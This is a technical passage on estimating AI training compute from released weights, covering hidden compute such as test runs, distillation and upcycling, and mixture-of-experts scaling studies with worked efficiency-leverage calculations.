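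Test scores don't help much in estimating training tokens either. Meta found that, for large compute budgets, quality barely changes when a developer shifts some compute from model size to tokens or back, so two models with similar scores can have quite different token counts.

Scores and weights together allow a useful check. Dividing the compute imputed from a model's scores by the FLOP per token derived from its weights gives the number of training tokens the estimate implies. If an investigator imputed 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to DeepSeek-V3, the implied count would be 170 trillion tokens, almost five times the largest count in the *UberWeb* table. That would suggest that the baseline is wrong for the model, most likely because it consists of dense or outdated models. The check catches only large errors, since an estimate three times too high would imply 44 trillion tokens, which is not absurd.

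### Compute that leaves no trace

Released weights come from one training run, but the developer may have spent compute on many others. DeepSeek states that its published cost excludes earlier research and test runs, though its report describes eight test models trained to compare design choices. The larger ones had 20.9 billion active parameters and were trained on 540 or 578 billion tokens. If all eight were separate runs, they took about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 11% of the main run. Each used more than 10^22 FLOP and would have needed approval under the MIRI draft. The weights also don't show failed or abandoned runs, although DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier version of the model.

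Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score, changes the weights, but the weights don't show how much of it was done. It also uses FLOP that the simple rule misses, because the model must first generate its answers, at one forward pass per token, and the developer may discard most of them. DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took only 0.2% of its chip time, so the omission hardly matters for that model. For a model with a long reinforcement learning phase, the missing FLOP could be a large part of the total, and an investigator with only the weights could not tell whether it was.

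Preparing the data takes compute too. Meta used its earlier Llama 2 chat model to label web documents by whether they met its quality requirements, then trained small classifiers on those labels to filter the rest. Synthetic data is generated by another model, and generating it can take more compute than training on it. Suppose a dense 405-billion-parameter model generates 1 trillion tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter model trains on them. Training the small model takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the text takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 17 times as much. The small model's weights reveal its size but not the compute used to generate its data, and its scores may be better than its own training compute would suggest.

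### When training used a different architecture

The calculation so far assumes that the developer trained the released architecture from the start, which is not true of upcycled models. In upcycling, the developer copies a finished dense model's feed-forward network into several experts, adds a router and continues training, so the copies diverge. The released weights are then those of a sparse model, though most of the compute may have been used to train the dense one.

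Suppose a dense model with 8 billion parameters, 6 billion of them in the feed-forward layers, trains on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer then makes eight copies of the feed-forward layers, with two active on each token, so the model now has 50 billion total and 14 billion active parameters. Training it on another 1 trillion tokens adds 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, for a total of 8.0 × 10^23. An investigator who knew only about the last trillion tokens would estimate about a tenth of that total. One who knew about all 16 trillion, but assumed that the sparse model had processed all of them, would estimate 1.3 × 10^24. That is 1.7 times too high, and it would wrongly put the model above the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban.

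Epoch AI's rule is to include the compute of any pretrained model that a developer used as a component, so its database would count both phases. Epoch can apply the rule only if the developer discloses the conversion. Experts that still closely resemble one another would be a clue to an undisclosed conversion, but further training should weaken it.

Expert pruning, which deletes the least useful experts after training to make the model smaller, causes a different error. If a user removed half of the 256 experts in each of DeepSeek-V3's sparse layers, the total would fall from 671 to 344 billion parameters. Each token would still use nine experts, so the active parameters and the estimated FLOP would stay practically the same, but the activation ratio would rise from 3.5% to 7.0%. An investigator who used this ratio to estimate the model's efficiency leverage would treat the model as less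 sparse than the one DeepSeek trained.

With distillation, a developer trains a model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can be dense even if the teacher was sparse, so the weights give no sign that a sparse model was involved. *Scaling with Collapse* shows how much the accounting can matter. It lists Google's dense model Gemma 3 12B three times, with identical scores but different compute:

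| Row | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.34 × 10^24 |
| with "forward" | 2.46 × 10^24 |
| with "forward" and "teacher" | 5.80 × 10^24 |

The sums fit a calculation that treats the larger Gemma 3 27B as the teacher. The first adds a third of that model's training compute, about what it takes to run the teacher over the training text without updating it, and the second adds all of its training compute. On this reading, the same model with the same scores could appear in a baseline at either end of a 4.3-fold range, depending on how the teacher's compute is counted. DeepSeek-V3 is a similar case on a smaller scale. DeepSeek used its R1 series of models to teach it reasoning skills during fine-tuning, and the 3.3 × 10^24 figure excludes the compute for those models.

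It would be best to leave distilled models out of a capability baseline, or at least to mark them, because they make a given amount of compute look more productive than it is for a model trained without a teacher.

### Parameters without FLOP, and FLOP without parameters

Lookup tables, like mixture-of-experts layers, can add many stored weights to a model while adding few operations per token, because the model fetches only a few rows for each token. Nearly every language model has a small one, the input embedding table. If a developer added a table of 200 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3, the total would rise to 871 billion, but the FLOP per token would grow only by the operations performed on the fetched rows. An investigator therefore has to identify such tables in the weights file and exclude them from the active parameter count. The tables' effect on capability can't be estimated from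 a baseline of models without them.

Repeated layers have the opposite effect. A model can send each token through the same layers several times, reusing the weights. If 10 billion parameters process every token four times, training takes 6 × 40 billion FLOP per token, and the simple rule, which counts each parameter once, gives a quarter of the true figure. Epoch AI's general method avoids this error by counting the connections a model computes instead of the weights it stores. When the configuration file states a fixed number of repetitions, the investigator can multiply by that number. In some designs, the model could set the number of repetitions separately for each token. The FLOP per token would then be an average over the training text, and only the developer's logs would show that average.

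## How much less compute does a sparse model need than an equally good dense one?

To measure efficiency leverage, researchers train dense and sparse models on the same data and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Most multipliers measured so far are between 1 and 7, depending on the design of the sparse model, the size of the run and what the researchers held equal.

On a graph of loss against training compute, dense models form one falling curve and sparse models form another below it. The leverage is the horizontal distance between the curves, expressed as a ratio of compute. Some researchers measure that distance directly, while others measure the vertical gap and convert it.

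### A formula for the leverage

Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models to measure the horizontal distance. In their starting design, each token used two of 64 experts, plus one shared expert. To study the activation ratio, they varied the pool from 2 to 256 experts while each token still used two. The total parameters grew with the pool, but the FLOP per token stayed nearly constant. They repeated this for six model sizes, with runs of up to 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

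At every compute budget the loss fell as the activation ratio fell, and the lowest ratio they tried, 0.8%, gave the lowest loss. They then fitted a curve of loss against compute for each ratio and compared it with the dense curve. One formula summarises the results:

EL = Â^(α + γ(log G)² + β log G), with α = a + d log C.

- C is the compute budget.
- G is the expert granularity, which they define as twice the model's width divided by the inner size of one expert. A higher G means smaller experts.
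- Â is the activation ratio A plus a small constant, 0.0163. (The full expression contains a second constant, but it is so large that it has no effect.)

The fitted coefficients are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, γ = 0.0167 and β = −0.117. Since Â is below 1 for any sparse model, a negative exponent gives a leverage above 1. The negative d makes the leverage grow with compute. The paper's text calls d positive, but with a positive d the leverage would fall as compute grows, contrary to what the experiments found.

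Their main example has an activation ratio of 3.1%, a granularity of 12 and a budget of 10^22 FLOP:

1. Â = 0.031 + 0.0163 = 0.0473.
2. α = 1.23 − 0.0761 × 22 = −0.444.
3. The granularity terms are 0.0167 × 3.585² − 0.117 × 3.585 = −0.205, where 3.585 is the base-2 logarithm of 12.
4. The exponent is −0.444 − 0.205 = −0.649, so EL = 0.0473^(−0.649) ≈ 7.2.

This agrees with the "over 7x" in the paper. The paper doesn't give the bases of its logarithms, but the calculation uses base 10 for C and base 2 for G because other bases don't fit the paper's results. A natural logarithm for C would give a leverage in the thousands. The formula peaks where the logarithm of G equals 3.5, which is a granularity of about 11 in base 2 and 33 with a natural logarithm. Tian and colleagues observed an optimum of around 12.

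With the same granularity and budget, other activation ratios give the following values.

| Activation ratio | Efficiency leverage |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 4.0 |
| 3.1% | 7.2 |
| 0.8% | 11 |

Because of the constant in Â, the leverage at this budget would not exceed about 14 even with an activation ratio close to zero.

Anyone who applies the formula to another model has to settle two questions of counting. The first, which also affects the team's token laws, is whether C leaves out the backward pass. If it does, a run that took 10^22 FLOP would enter the formula as 3.3 × 10^21, and the leverage would be 6.5 instead of 7.2.

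The second question is whether the activation ratio includes shared experts. Tian and colleagues define it to include them, but their 3.1% is 2 out of 64, which leaves out the shared expert. Their test models with a granularity of 12 activated 12 of 384 selectable experts and also had 6 shared ones. By their definition, the ratio was 18 out of 390, or 4.6%, which would give a leverage of 6.0. For a model with many shared experts, the ratio without them is therefore the safer input.

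### The test with Ling-mini-beta

A budget of 10^22 FLOP is 17 times the compute of the largest run behind the activation-ratio results, so the 7.2 figure is an extrapolation. To check it, Tian and colleagues trained a sparse model, Ling-mini-beta, and a dense model on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta has 20 layers, a width of 2,048 and 384 experts. Each token uses 12 of those experts plus one shared expert. The dense model has 28 layers and a width of 4,096. Both use the same kind of attention, and the team set each model's learning rate with a rule fitted to its architecture.

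The dense model learned faster at first, and Ling-mini-beta caught up only late in the run. Their final losses differed by about 0.01. The paper is inconsistent about which was lower. Its introduction gives Ling-mini-beta the lower loss, but a later passage describes it as nearly matching the dense model. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on the team's benchmarks, and the dense model averaged 44.0.

The dense model has 6.11 billion active parameters and Ling-mini-beta has 0.855 billion, a ratio of 7.1. Tian and colleagues present this ratio as confirmation of the predicted leverage. But the counts leave out the vocabulary tables, and they don't reflect the compute that attention uses to compare tokens. A formula in the paper's appendix covers both. The table applies it to the two models for one forward pass on texts of 4,096 tokens, treating every layer of Ling-mini-beta as sparse.

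| Billion FLOP per token | Dense model | Ling-mini-beta | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers or experts | 9.9 | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| Attention matrices | 1.4 | 0.25 | 5.6 |
| Attention comparisons | 1.9 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| Output matrix | 1.0 | 0.52 | 2.0 |
| Total | 14.2 | 2.6 | 5.4 |

By this count, the dense model took 5.4 times as much compute, not 7.1. With texts of 8,192 tokens, the maximum for both models, the ratio would be 4.9. The saving is largest in the feed-forward layers. The other parts save less, which lowers the overall ratio, especially in a small model with a vocabulary of 126,464 tokens.

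Either figure can be right, but an investigator has to count the leverage by the same method as the baseline compute. If the baseline compute was calculated as six times the active parameters times the tokens, excluding the vocabulary tables, a factor of about 7 is right. If it includes attention comparisons and the output matrix, the factor for this pair is closer to 5.

The test also doesn't settle whether C in the formula is the compute of the sparse model or of its dense counterpart, and the paper's definition doesn't specify. Counting only forward passes, the dense run took 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP and the sparse run 2.6 × 10^21. With Ling-mini-beta's activation ratio of 3.4%, the formula predicts a leverage of 7.2 from the dense run's compute and 6.1 from the sparse run's.

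### Loss at equal compute

Abnar and colleagues fixed the compute budget and asked which model gave the lowest loss. Their budgets ran from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP, and the share of inactive experts ranged from 0 to 98%. They trained on RedPajama, an open collection of web pages, code and other text, and adjusted the learning rate and several other settings during the study. For each budget they fitted a smooth surface that gives the loss as a function of total parameters and sparsity.

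When total parameters could grow, loss fell steadily as sparsity increased at every compute budget. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters. They therefore needed less compute per token and could train on more text within the same budget. This supports the Ling team's main finding with different data and a different training setup.

The study reports how much lower the loss is for the same compute. It doesn't give the leverage, which is how much less compute gives the same loss. Calculating that requires a law for how loss depends on compute.

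Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted such a law to dense and sparse models together. They trained more than 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters. Each token used exactly one expert, and each expert was as large as the feed-forward layer of the matching dense model. For a given number of experts, the law has the form

loss = m · N^μ + n · D^ν + c.

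N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant c, 1.36, is a floor that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. The other coefficients depend on the number of experts:

| | m | μ | n | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 30.4 | −0.182 | 54.0 | −0.197 |
| 32 experts | 16.5 | −0.156 | 234.7 | −0.265 |

The first term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the second is the loss from limited data. With 32 experts, the first term is smaller than the dense model's up to about 14 billion active parameters, because the sparse model has many more weights in total. Above that size, which is about five times that of the largest model in the study, the law predicts a slightly larger first term than the dense model's. The second term starts higher than the dense model's but shrinks faster as tokens are added.

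A dense model trained with 10^20 FLOP reaches its lowest loss, 2.59 according to the law, with 1.7 billion parameters and 9.7 billion tokens. A model with 32 experts can reach the same loss with as little as 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, using 0.35 billion active parameters and 17 billion tokens. The leverage is the ratio of the two amounts of compute, or 2.8. The table below gives the results of the same calculation for other cases.

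| Number of experts | Leverage against a dense run of 10^20 FLOP | Leverage against a dense run of 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 32 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

The right-hand column is less reliable, because the largest run in the study took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP.

With one of 32 experts active, these models have an activation ratio of 3.1%, the same as in the Ling team's example, but their leverage is 2.8 or 3.3 instead of 7.2. Most of the difference comes from expert size and the amount of compute. The Ling team's coarsest models had a granularity of 2, and its formula gives a leverage of 3.3 at that granularity and 10^20 FLOP, not far from 2.8. Using smaller experts, at a granularity of 12, raises the leverage to 4.6, and also using a hundred times more compute raises it to 7.2. Ludziejewski and colleagues expect that smaller experts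 would increase the benefits they measured.

Two studies by different teams, using different data and fitting methods, roughly agree for similar designs. The activation ratio alone is not enough to determine the leverage.

### From a loss gap to a multiplier

Often the only published figures are the losses of a dense model and a sparse model with the same number of active parameters. In *The qs Inequality*, Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), of the chip company AMD, convert such a pair into a multiplier. They mainly want to know whether sparse models cost more to run than equally good dense ones, so they need to work out how large the equally good dense model would be.

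They assume that the loss of dense models falls as a power of the number of parameters:

loss ∝ N^(−0.076).

Solving for the size of the dense model gives

multiplier = (dense loss / sparse loss)^(1/0.076).

Their example is DeepSpeed-MoE, a family of sparse models from Microsoft. A dense model with 1.3 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.34, and a sparse one with the same number of active parameters reached 2.12. The ratio of the losses is 1.104, and raising it to the power 13.2 gives a compute multiplier of 3.7. With 350 million active parameters, the dense model's loss was 2.60 and the sparse model's was 2.29, which gives a multiplier of 5.3. For other sparse models of that generation, including Google's GLaM and Switch Transformer, they infer multipliers of about 3 to 6.

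The large power makes the method sensitive to small differences in loss. If the dense model's loss is 1% higher than the sparse model's, the multiplier is 1.14, and a gap of 5% gives 1.9. This is because loss falls so slowly with size that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in size. Anything that shifts one of the two losses by a few percent, such as a different test set or a poorly chosen learning rate, greatly changes the multiplier.

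The result also depends on the assumed scaling law. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena leave out the floor below which loss cannot fall, noting that it would only rescale the multiplier. That is reasonable for their qualitative comparison, but inferring compute requires knowing the size of the multiplier. The next table compares their rule with the dense law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, which includes a floor.

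| Dense loss higher by | Power law without a floor | Law with a floor, dense run of 10^20 FLOP | Law with a floor, dense run of 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 9.6 | 20 |

A 5% gap can therefore mean a multiplier of 2 or of 4. The closer a dense model is to the floor, the more compute it needs for each further improvement, and a rule without a floor does not account for this.

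The columns also measure slightly different things. The first is how many times larger the dense model would have to be, because the exponent 0.076 applies to the number of parameters. The others are how many times more compute it would need, with the number of training tokens adjusted as well. The size and compute multipliers are equal only if the larger dense model trains on the same number of tokens. A developer would normally train a larger model on more text, which makes the compute multiplier higher.

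The final losses of Ling-mini-beta and its dense counterpart differed by about 0.01. Under the law with a floor, that difference corresponds to about 14% of the compute for a dense run of 10^22 FLOP. If the same holds for the Ling team's data, the leverage of 7.1 could actually be anywhere from 6.2 to 8.1, depending on which model was ahead.

### What "dense equivalent" depends on

Leverage is a ratio, so a weak dense model raises it just as a strong sparse model does. The choice of learning rate often distorts the comparison. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls as the number of experts rises. By their rule, a model with 32 experts should train at about 42% of the best rate for a dense model with the same active parameters, so using one rate for both would handicap one of them. If poor tuning left the dense model's loss 1% too high, the leverage would be 14%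 to 30% too high, based on the table above.

Tian and colleagues give this as one reason why their multipliers usually stayed below 10, while an earlier study of fine-grained experts (Ludziejewski et al., 2024) found multipliers above 10. The earlier study used the same settings in all its experiments. Its models were also sparser, with one expert in 64 active instead of one in 32, so tuning probably explains only part of the difference.

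The amount of training text matters even more. One can compare dense and sparse models trained on the same number of tokens, or with compute divided between size and tokens in the best way for each. The law of Ludziejewski and colleagues gives the following leverages for the smallest model with 32 experts that could match the earlier dense model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, if both were trained on the same text.

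| Training tokens | Leverage |
|---|---|
| 3.2 billion each, a third of the dense model's best amount | 1.8 |
| 9.7 billion each, the dense model's best amount | 2.6 |
| 97 billion each, ten times that amount | 3.3 |
| Each model at its own best amount | 2.8 |

With a tenth of the training text that would be best for the dense model, the law predicts no advantage for the sparse model, though it fits poorly when a model is trained on fewer tokens than it has parameters. Sparse models need more text before their extra weights help, which is also why Ling-mini-beta lagged early in its run.

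This may explain an older result that seems to contradict the others. Clark and colleagues (2022) trained models of many sizes on one fixed dataset and concluded that the advantage of sparse models disappears beyond a certain size. Tian and colleagues argue that the larger sparse models in that comparison were undertrained. In their own study, they increased the number of tokens along with the compute, and sparse models stayed ahead at every size.

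Companies usually train well past the compute-optimal number of tokens, so leverage measured on well-trained models, like the Ling team's, is closer to their practice than leverage measured with scarce data. In the Ling-mini-beta test, the team trained both models on the same trillion tokens. By the team's scaling laws, this was about five times the compute-optimal number for the dense model and more than six times the compute-optimal number for the sparse one.

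A third possibility is to hold total parameters equal, as when limited memory stops a developer from adding experts. Abnar and colleagues found that loss then no longer falls steadily with sparsity but is lowest at some intermediate level. For models with up to about 500 million total parameters, the dense version was best at most compute budgets. In their detailed analysis, more compute also favoured less sparse models at the same total size, although the paper's summary states the opposite.

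Ludziejewski and colleagues' law gives a similar pattern. With 80 gigabytes of memory, the capacity of one H100 chip, the best number of experts is 16 for a training budget of 10^22 FLOP and 8 for 10^23, and a dense model is best at 10^24. Their experiments also show that sparse models can outperform dense ones when memory is limited. Sparse models with two and four experts reached a lower loss than a dense model of the same total size, 1.1 billion parameters, trained with the same compute. This held even when the dense model trained on more than the optimal number of tokens for it.

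In *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), mostly at Tencent, fitted a law to 446 runs. With total parameters and tokens fixed, they found that loss is lowest when 20% to 43% of all parameters are active, with the lower end for the largest models. DeepSeek-V3 is much sparser, with 5.5% active. But because the number of tokens doesn't change, every added active parameter also adds compute, so the result doesn't show that denser models use compute better. Zhao and colleagues recognise this, and suggest a share of 5% to 9% if one stops adding active parameters when the gain becomes too small.

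Their optimum therefore gives the lowest loss regardless of compute, and an investigator can't turn it into a leverage. To estimate a dense-equivalent figure for a released sparse model, an investigator has to compare it with a dense model at equal loss. The dense model's size and number of tokens should be those that reach that loss with the least compute, or at least be typical of the dense models in the baseline.

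## How much do expert count, expert size and routing matter?

Besides the activation ratio, efficiency leverage depends on expert size, routing and how compute is divided between attention and experts. Researchers disagree about the effects of several of these factors, partly because they define terms differently, so an investigator has to convert their figures to common definitions before comparing them.

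### Converting between definitions

Abnar and colleagues measure sparsity as the share of experts that a token leaves unused, as does *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) instead uses the share of all the model's parameters that a token leaves unused. Other papers use the ratio of stored to used weights. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) calculates it for the feed-forward weights, and *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates it for the whole model except its vocabulary tables.

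Granularity has at least three definitions, all of which compare an expert's inner size (the length of the vector it computes before its final matrix) with a reference length. Tian and colleagues use twice the model's width as the reference. The 2024 study of fine-grained experts by Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues uses four times the width, and Sarkar and colleagues use the inner size of the dense layer that the experts replace. Li, Rothermel and colleagues invert the ratio, so a smaller number means a smaller expert.

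| Quantity | Calculation | Used by | DeepSeek-V3 | Ling-mini-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity by experts | 1 − used / stored experts | Li, Jiang and colleagues | 96.5% | 96.6% |
| Sparsity by parameters | 1 − active / total parameters | Sarkar and colleagues | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Feed-forward ratio | stored / used weights in a sparse layer | Li, Rothermel and colleagues | 29 | 30 |
| Whole-model ratio | total / active parameters | Wan and colleagues | 19 | 20 |
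| Granularity | 2 × width / expert size | Tian and colleagues | 7 | 11 |
| Granularity | dense layer's inner size / expert size | Sarkar and colleagues | 9 | 13 |
| Granularity | 4 × width / expert size | Krajewski and colleagues | 14 | 21 |
| Relative expert size | expert size / (4 × width) | Li, Rothermel and colleagues | 1/14 | 1/21 |

A token uses 3.5% of the experts but 5.5% of the parameters, which leaves 96.5% and 94.5% inactive. If an investigator put 94.5% instead of 96.5% into the Ling team's leverage formula at 10^22 FLOP, the leverage would be about 5.5 instead of 6.9.

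### Expert count

Li, Rothermel and colleagues, at the University of Washington and New York University, ran the widest search of these designs so far. They trained more than 2,000 models with 10 million to 300 million active parameters and up to 6.6 billion total parameters. They varied the number of experts from 2 to 1,024 and the size of each expert from a full dense layer down to 1/64 of one. For each token, the router picked enough experts to add up to one dense layer, such as four experts of a quarter the size. Models with the same number of active parameters therefore used the same amount of computation per token and differed only in their unused weights.

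In models with at least 50 million active parameters, loss kept falling as the number of unused weights grew, whether the extra weights came from more experts or larger ones. This held up to the highest ratios of stored to used expert weights tested, which were 128 for the 50-million models and 64 for the larger ones.

In a control experiment, researchers divided a dense layer into two, four or eight smaller networks and kept all of them active, so the model gained no parameters. Loss increased at every model size. Dividing the layer is useful only because it lets a model store more weights than it uses.

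The paper shows most of its effects in graphs, so an investigator can't get a leverage figure from it. Its one table of losses contradicts the text. In the table, the dense model with 50 million active parameters has a loss of 5.38, and a sparse model of the same active size with 64 half-size experts has a loss of 5.70, averaged over five runs each. The spread between runs was only about 0.02, so chance does not explain the difference. The runs were also short. At about 20 training tokens per active parameter, the largest models used roughly 10^19 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the compute in the Ling team's largest runs.

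Still, Sarkar and colleagues found the same trend in models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters. Their fitted loss falls as sparsity rises at every compute budget, up to the sparsest models in their data. Tian and colleagues had already reported this trend, as had Abnar and colleagues.

Wan and colleagues seem to disagree, but their result is about how to divide the active parameters and doesn't show whether adding more experts would help. Across more than 670 sparse models, they found that loss barely changed while total parameters were between 18 and 25 times the active ones. They always used 8 of 288 selectable experts plus a shared one, so the ratio could rise only if the experts took a larger share of the active parameters from attention and the dense layers. By their formula, experts hold 55% of the active parameters at a ratio of 18 and 77% at a ratio of 25.

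### Expert size

The next table gives the best expert sizes as multiples of the model's width d. The conversion for Sarkar and colleagues is based on an assumed inner size of 4d for the dense layer, which is common but which they do not specify.

| Study | Best value in its own units | Best expert inner size |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 50 million active parameters | 1/4 to 1/2 | d to 2d |
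| Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 110 million | 1/8 to 1/4 | d/2 to d |
| Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 300 million | 1/8 or less | d/2 or less |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 4 to 8 | d/2 to d |
| Tian and colleagues | 8 to 12 | d/6 to d/4 |

Krajewski and colleagues, by contrast, found that smaller experts were always better. Tian and colleagues think this is partly because the two studies define granularity differently. An expert with a granularity of 16 in the older study is twice as large as one with a granularity of 16 in theirs. It would have a granularity of 8 in their units, and their loss had not started to rise at that point. The older study's uniform training settings may also have contributed.

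The disagreement between the Ling team and Li, Rothermel and colleagues is harder to explain. Li, Rothermel and colleagues suggest that the Ling team changed expert count and size together instead of separately. But in this comparison both teams kept the total weights fixed and traded the number of experts against their size.

Differences in training may matter more. Li, Rothermel and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, chosen to suit their larger models. The Ling team adjusted the learning rate to each compute budget and trained well past the compute-optimal number of tokens. Smaller and more numerous experts may need that extra text, since each sees a smaller share of it. Li, Rothermel and colleagues found a hint of this when they trained their 10-million models on 20 times as many tokens and their 20-million models on 5 times as many. The best balance of expert size and count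 then resembled that of the 50-million models, which had a similar compute budget. The best expert size may therefore depend on compute as well as on active parameters.

Whatever the best size is, the cost of missing it is modest. At an activation ratio of 3.1%, the Ling team's formula gives these leverages relative to a granularity of 2:

| Granularity (2 × width / expert size) | Relative leverage |
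|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.23 |
| 8 | 1.36 |
| 12 | 1.38 |
| 16 | 1.36 |

DeepSeek-V3, with a granularity of 7, would lose less than 3% compared with the best value. Confusing two definitions in this region would hardly change an investigator's estimate.

Sarkar and colleagues' law allows a second measurement. It puts granularity into a single term of the loss:

0.7123 / ((1 − S)^0.5567 · N^0.1702 · G^0.9513),

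where S is the sparsity by parameters, N the total parameters and G the granularity in their units. For a model with 10 billion total parameters and 95% sparsity, the term is 0.075 at G = 1 and 0.020 at G = 4. If the model had trained on 100 billion tokens, it would need about 1.8 times as many to make up that difference of 0.055 without smaller experts. Going on to G = 8 should lower the loss by another 0.010, but in the actual runs loss stayed level or rose slightly. The law is therefore unreliable for very small experts.

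### Load balancing and underused experts

A router left to itself tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then receive most of the training and become better choices, while the others hardly learn. Developers usually counter this by adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = n · Σ f_i · P_i, summed over the n experts.

Here f_i is the share of tokens that expert i receives and P_i is its share of the router's probability. With four experts and even routing, every share is 1/4 and the penalty is 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1. If one expert receives all the tokens and all the probability, the penalty is 4. A coefficient sets the penalty's weight relative to the loss from predicting text. DeepSeek also uses a second balancing method, which gives each expert a bias, a number that the model adds to its score. After every training step, the bias goes down slightly for overloaded experts and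 up for underused ones.

Li, Rothermel and colleagues compared two strengths of the penalty, with and without the bias. The weak penalty without the bias did worst at all model sizes. Up to 128 experts, no setting was clearly best. With several hundred experts, the bias increased loss, probably because its fixed step of 0.001 was too coarse for so many experts.

Even a router that is balanced on average sends too many tokens to some experts in a particular batch. Suppose 6,400 tokens each go to one of 64 experts. The average load is 100 tokens per expert, and a developer might reserve space for 200, a capacity factor of 2. If the router assigns 260 tokens to the same expert, 60 don't fit. The program may send those 60 to the experts the router ranked next for them, or drop them. Dropped tokens skip the expert and go on to the next layer.

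Dropless routing lets each expert process as many tokens as it receives, so none are dropped. In *Slicing and Dicing* it gave a small but consistent improvement. The advantage disappeared with 1,024 experts, possibly because tokens overflow less often when the average load is low.

Poor balance also makes the stored parameter count misleading. Suppose a layer has 256 experts and each token uses two, but 192 of the experts receive almost no tokens. The activation ratio calculated from the released files is 0.8%, which corresponds to a leverage of 11 at 10^22 FLOP and a granularity of 12. In practice the router chooses among 64 experts, so the useful ratio is 3.1% and the leverage is about 7.2. Dividing the dense-equivalent compute by 11 instead of 7.2 would underestimate the actual compute by a factor of 1.5.

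This is only an illustration, because none of these studies measured how much a given imbalance reduces leverage. Tian and colleagues did show that imbalance matters. When they cut the coefficient of the balancing penalty to a tenth of its usual value, performance fell and the best granularity dropped from about 12 to between 6 and 8. Lower granularity means fewer, larger experts, which are easier for a weak router to use. Sarkar and colleagues likewise treat stable routing as a condition for fitting a scaling law. For each token, they used random noise to shortlist more than K experts, then chose the final K from the shortlist without noise, so that experts just below the cut could also get some tokens.

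If a model's weights are released, an investigator can run it and count how many tokens each expert receives. The test text should cover several languages, code and mathematics, since an expert that receives few tokens from English prose may receive many from other kinds of text. The weights don't show how many tokens the developer dropped during training.

The number of experts active per token matters mainly when it is small. In *Slicing and Dicing*, loss improved as experts grew to half the dense layer's size, with two active per token, but got worse with one full-size expert. Li, Rothermel and colleagues suggest that with one expert active, each token trains only one row of the router's matrix, so the router learns less about how the experts compare. This may be another reason Ludziejewski and colleagues, who always used one full-size expert, measured lower leverage than the Ling team.

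### Shared experts and other variations

Tian and colleagues varied the proportion of active experts that were shared from none to 83%, and found that 17% was best below 10^20 FLOP and 8% above it. They recommend a single shared expert for large models. Li, Rothermel and colleagues tried shared experts of an eighth, a quarter and half of the dense layer's size, and loss was the same or slightly worse every time. They report that Zhao and colleagues consider shared experts essential, but that the developers of OLMoE, an open sparse model, also found them harmful.

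The size of the shared expert may explain part of the conflict. The smallest one in *Slicing and Dicing* took 12.5% of the active expert weights, more than the 8% that Tian and colleagues recommend for large runs. Size doesn't explain the conflict for smaller runs, where they preferred 17%. A shared expert may also compensate for imperfect routing, because it processes every token whatever the router does. Li, Rothermel and colleagues used dropless routing in their main comparisons, so a shared expert may have had less to compensate for.

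Both teams agree that the effect is small. An investigator needs to count shared experts in the active parameters but has little reason to adjust the leverage for them. The same goes for two other variations:

- Li, Rothermel and colleagues mixed two sizes of expert in one layer. The results fell between those of the two uniform designs.
- Tian and colleagues made the first one to three of 60 layers dense, much as DeepSeek did with three of 61. The leverage over the fully sparse version stayed close to 1.

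### Attention and experts

Developers also have to decide how to divide a model's compute between attention and experts. Li, Jiang and colleagues varied this division at a fixed compute per token and fitted the best ratio r of expert FLOP to attention FLOP:

r = α · C^β, with α = 6.7 × 10^−5 · (1 − S)^−1.23 and β = 0.24 · (1 − S)^0.21.

S is the sparsity by experts. The paper describes C both as total training compute and as compute per token, but only the total gives plausible ratios. The share of compute that should go to attention is 1 / (1 + r):

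| Total training compute | 10% of experts active | 3.5% of experts active |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 49% | 51% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 33% | 37% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 20% | 25% |

Larger runs should devote a larger share of their compute to experts, and sparser models should devote a larger share to attention. DeepSeek-V3 uses 40% to 47% of its attention and feed-forward compute for attention, depending on how one counts the comparisons between tokens. The formula gives about 23% at that scale, but DeepSeek-V3 used far more compute than most scaling experiments.

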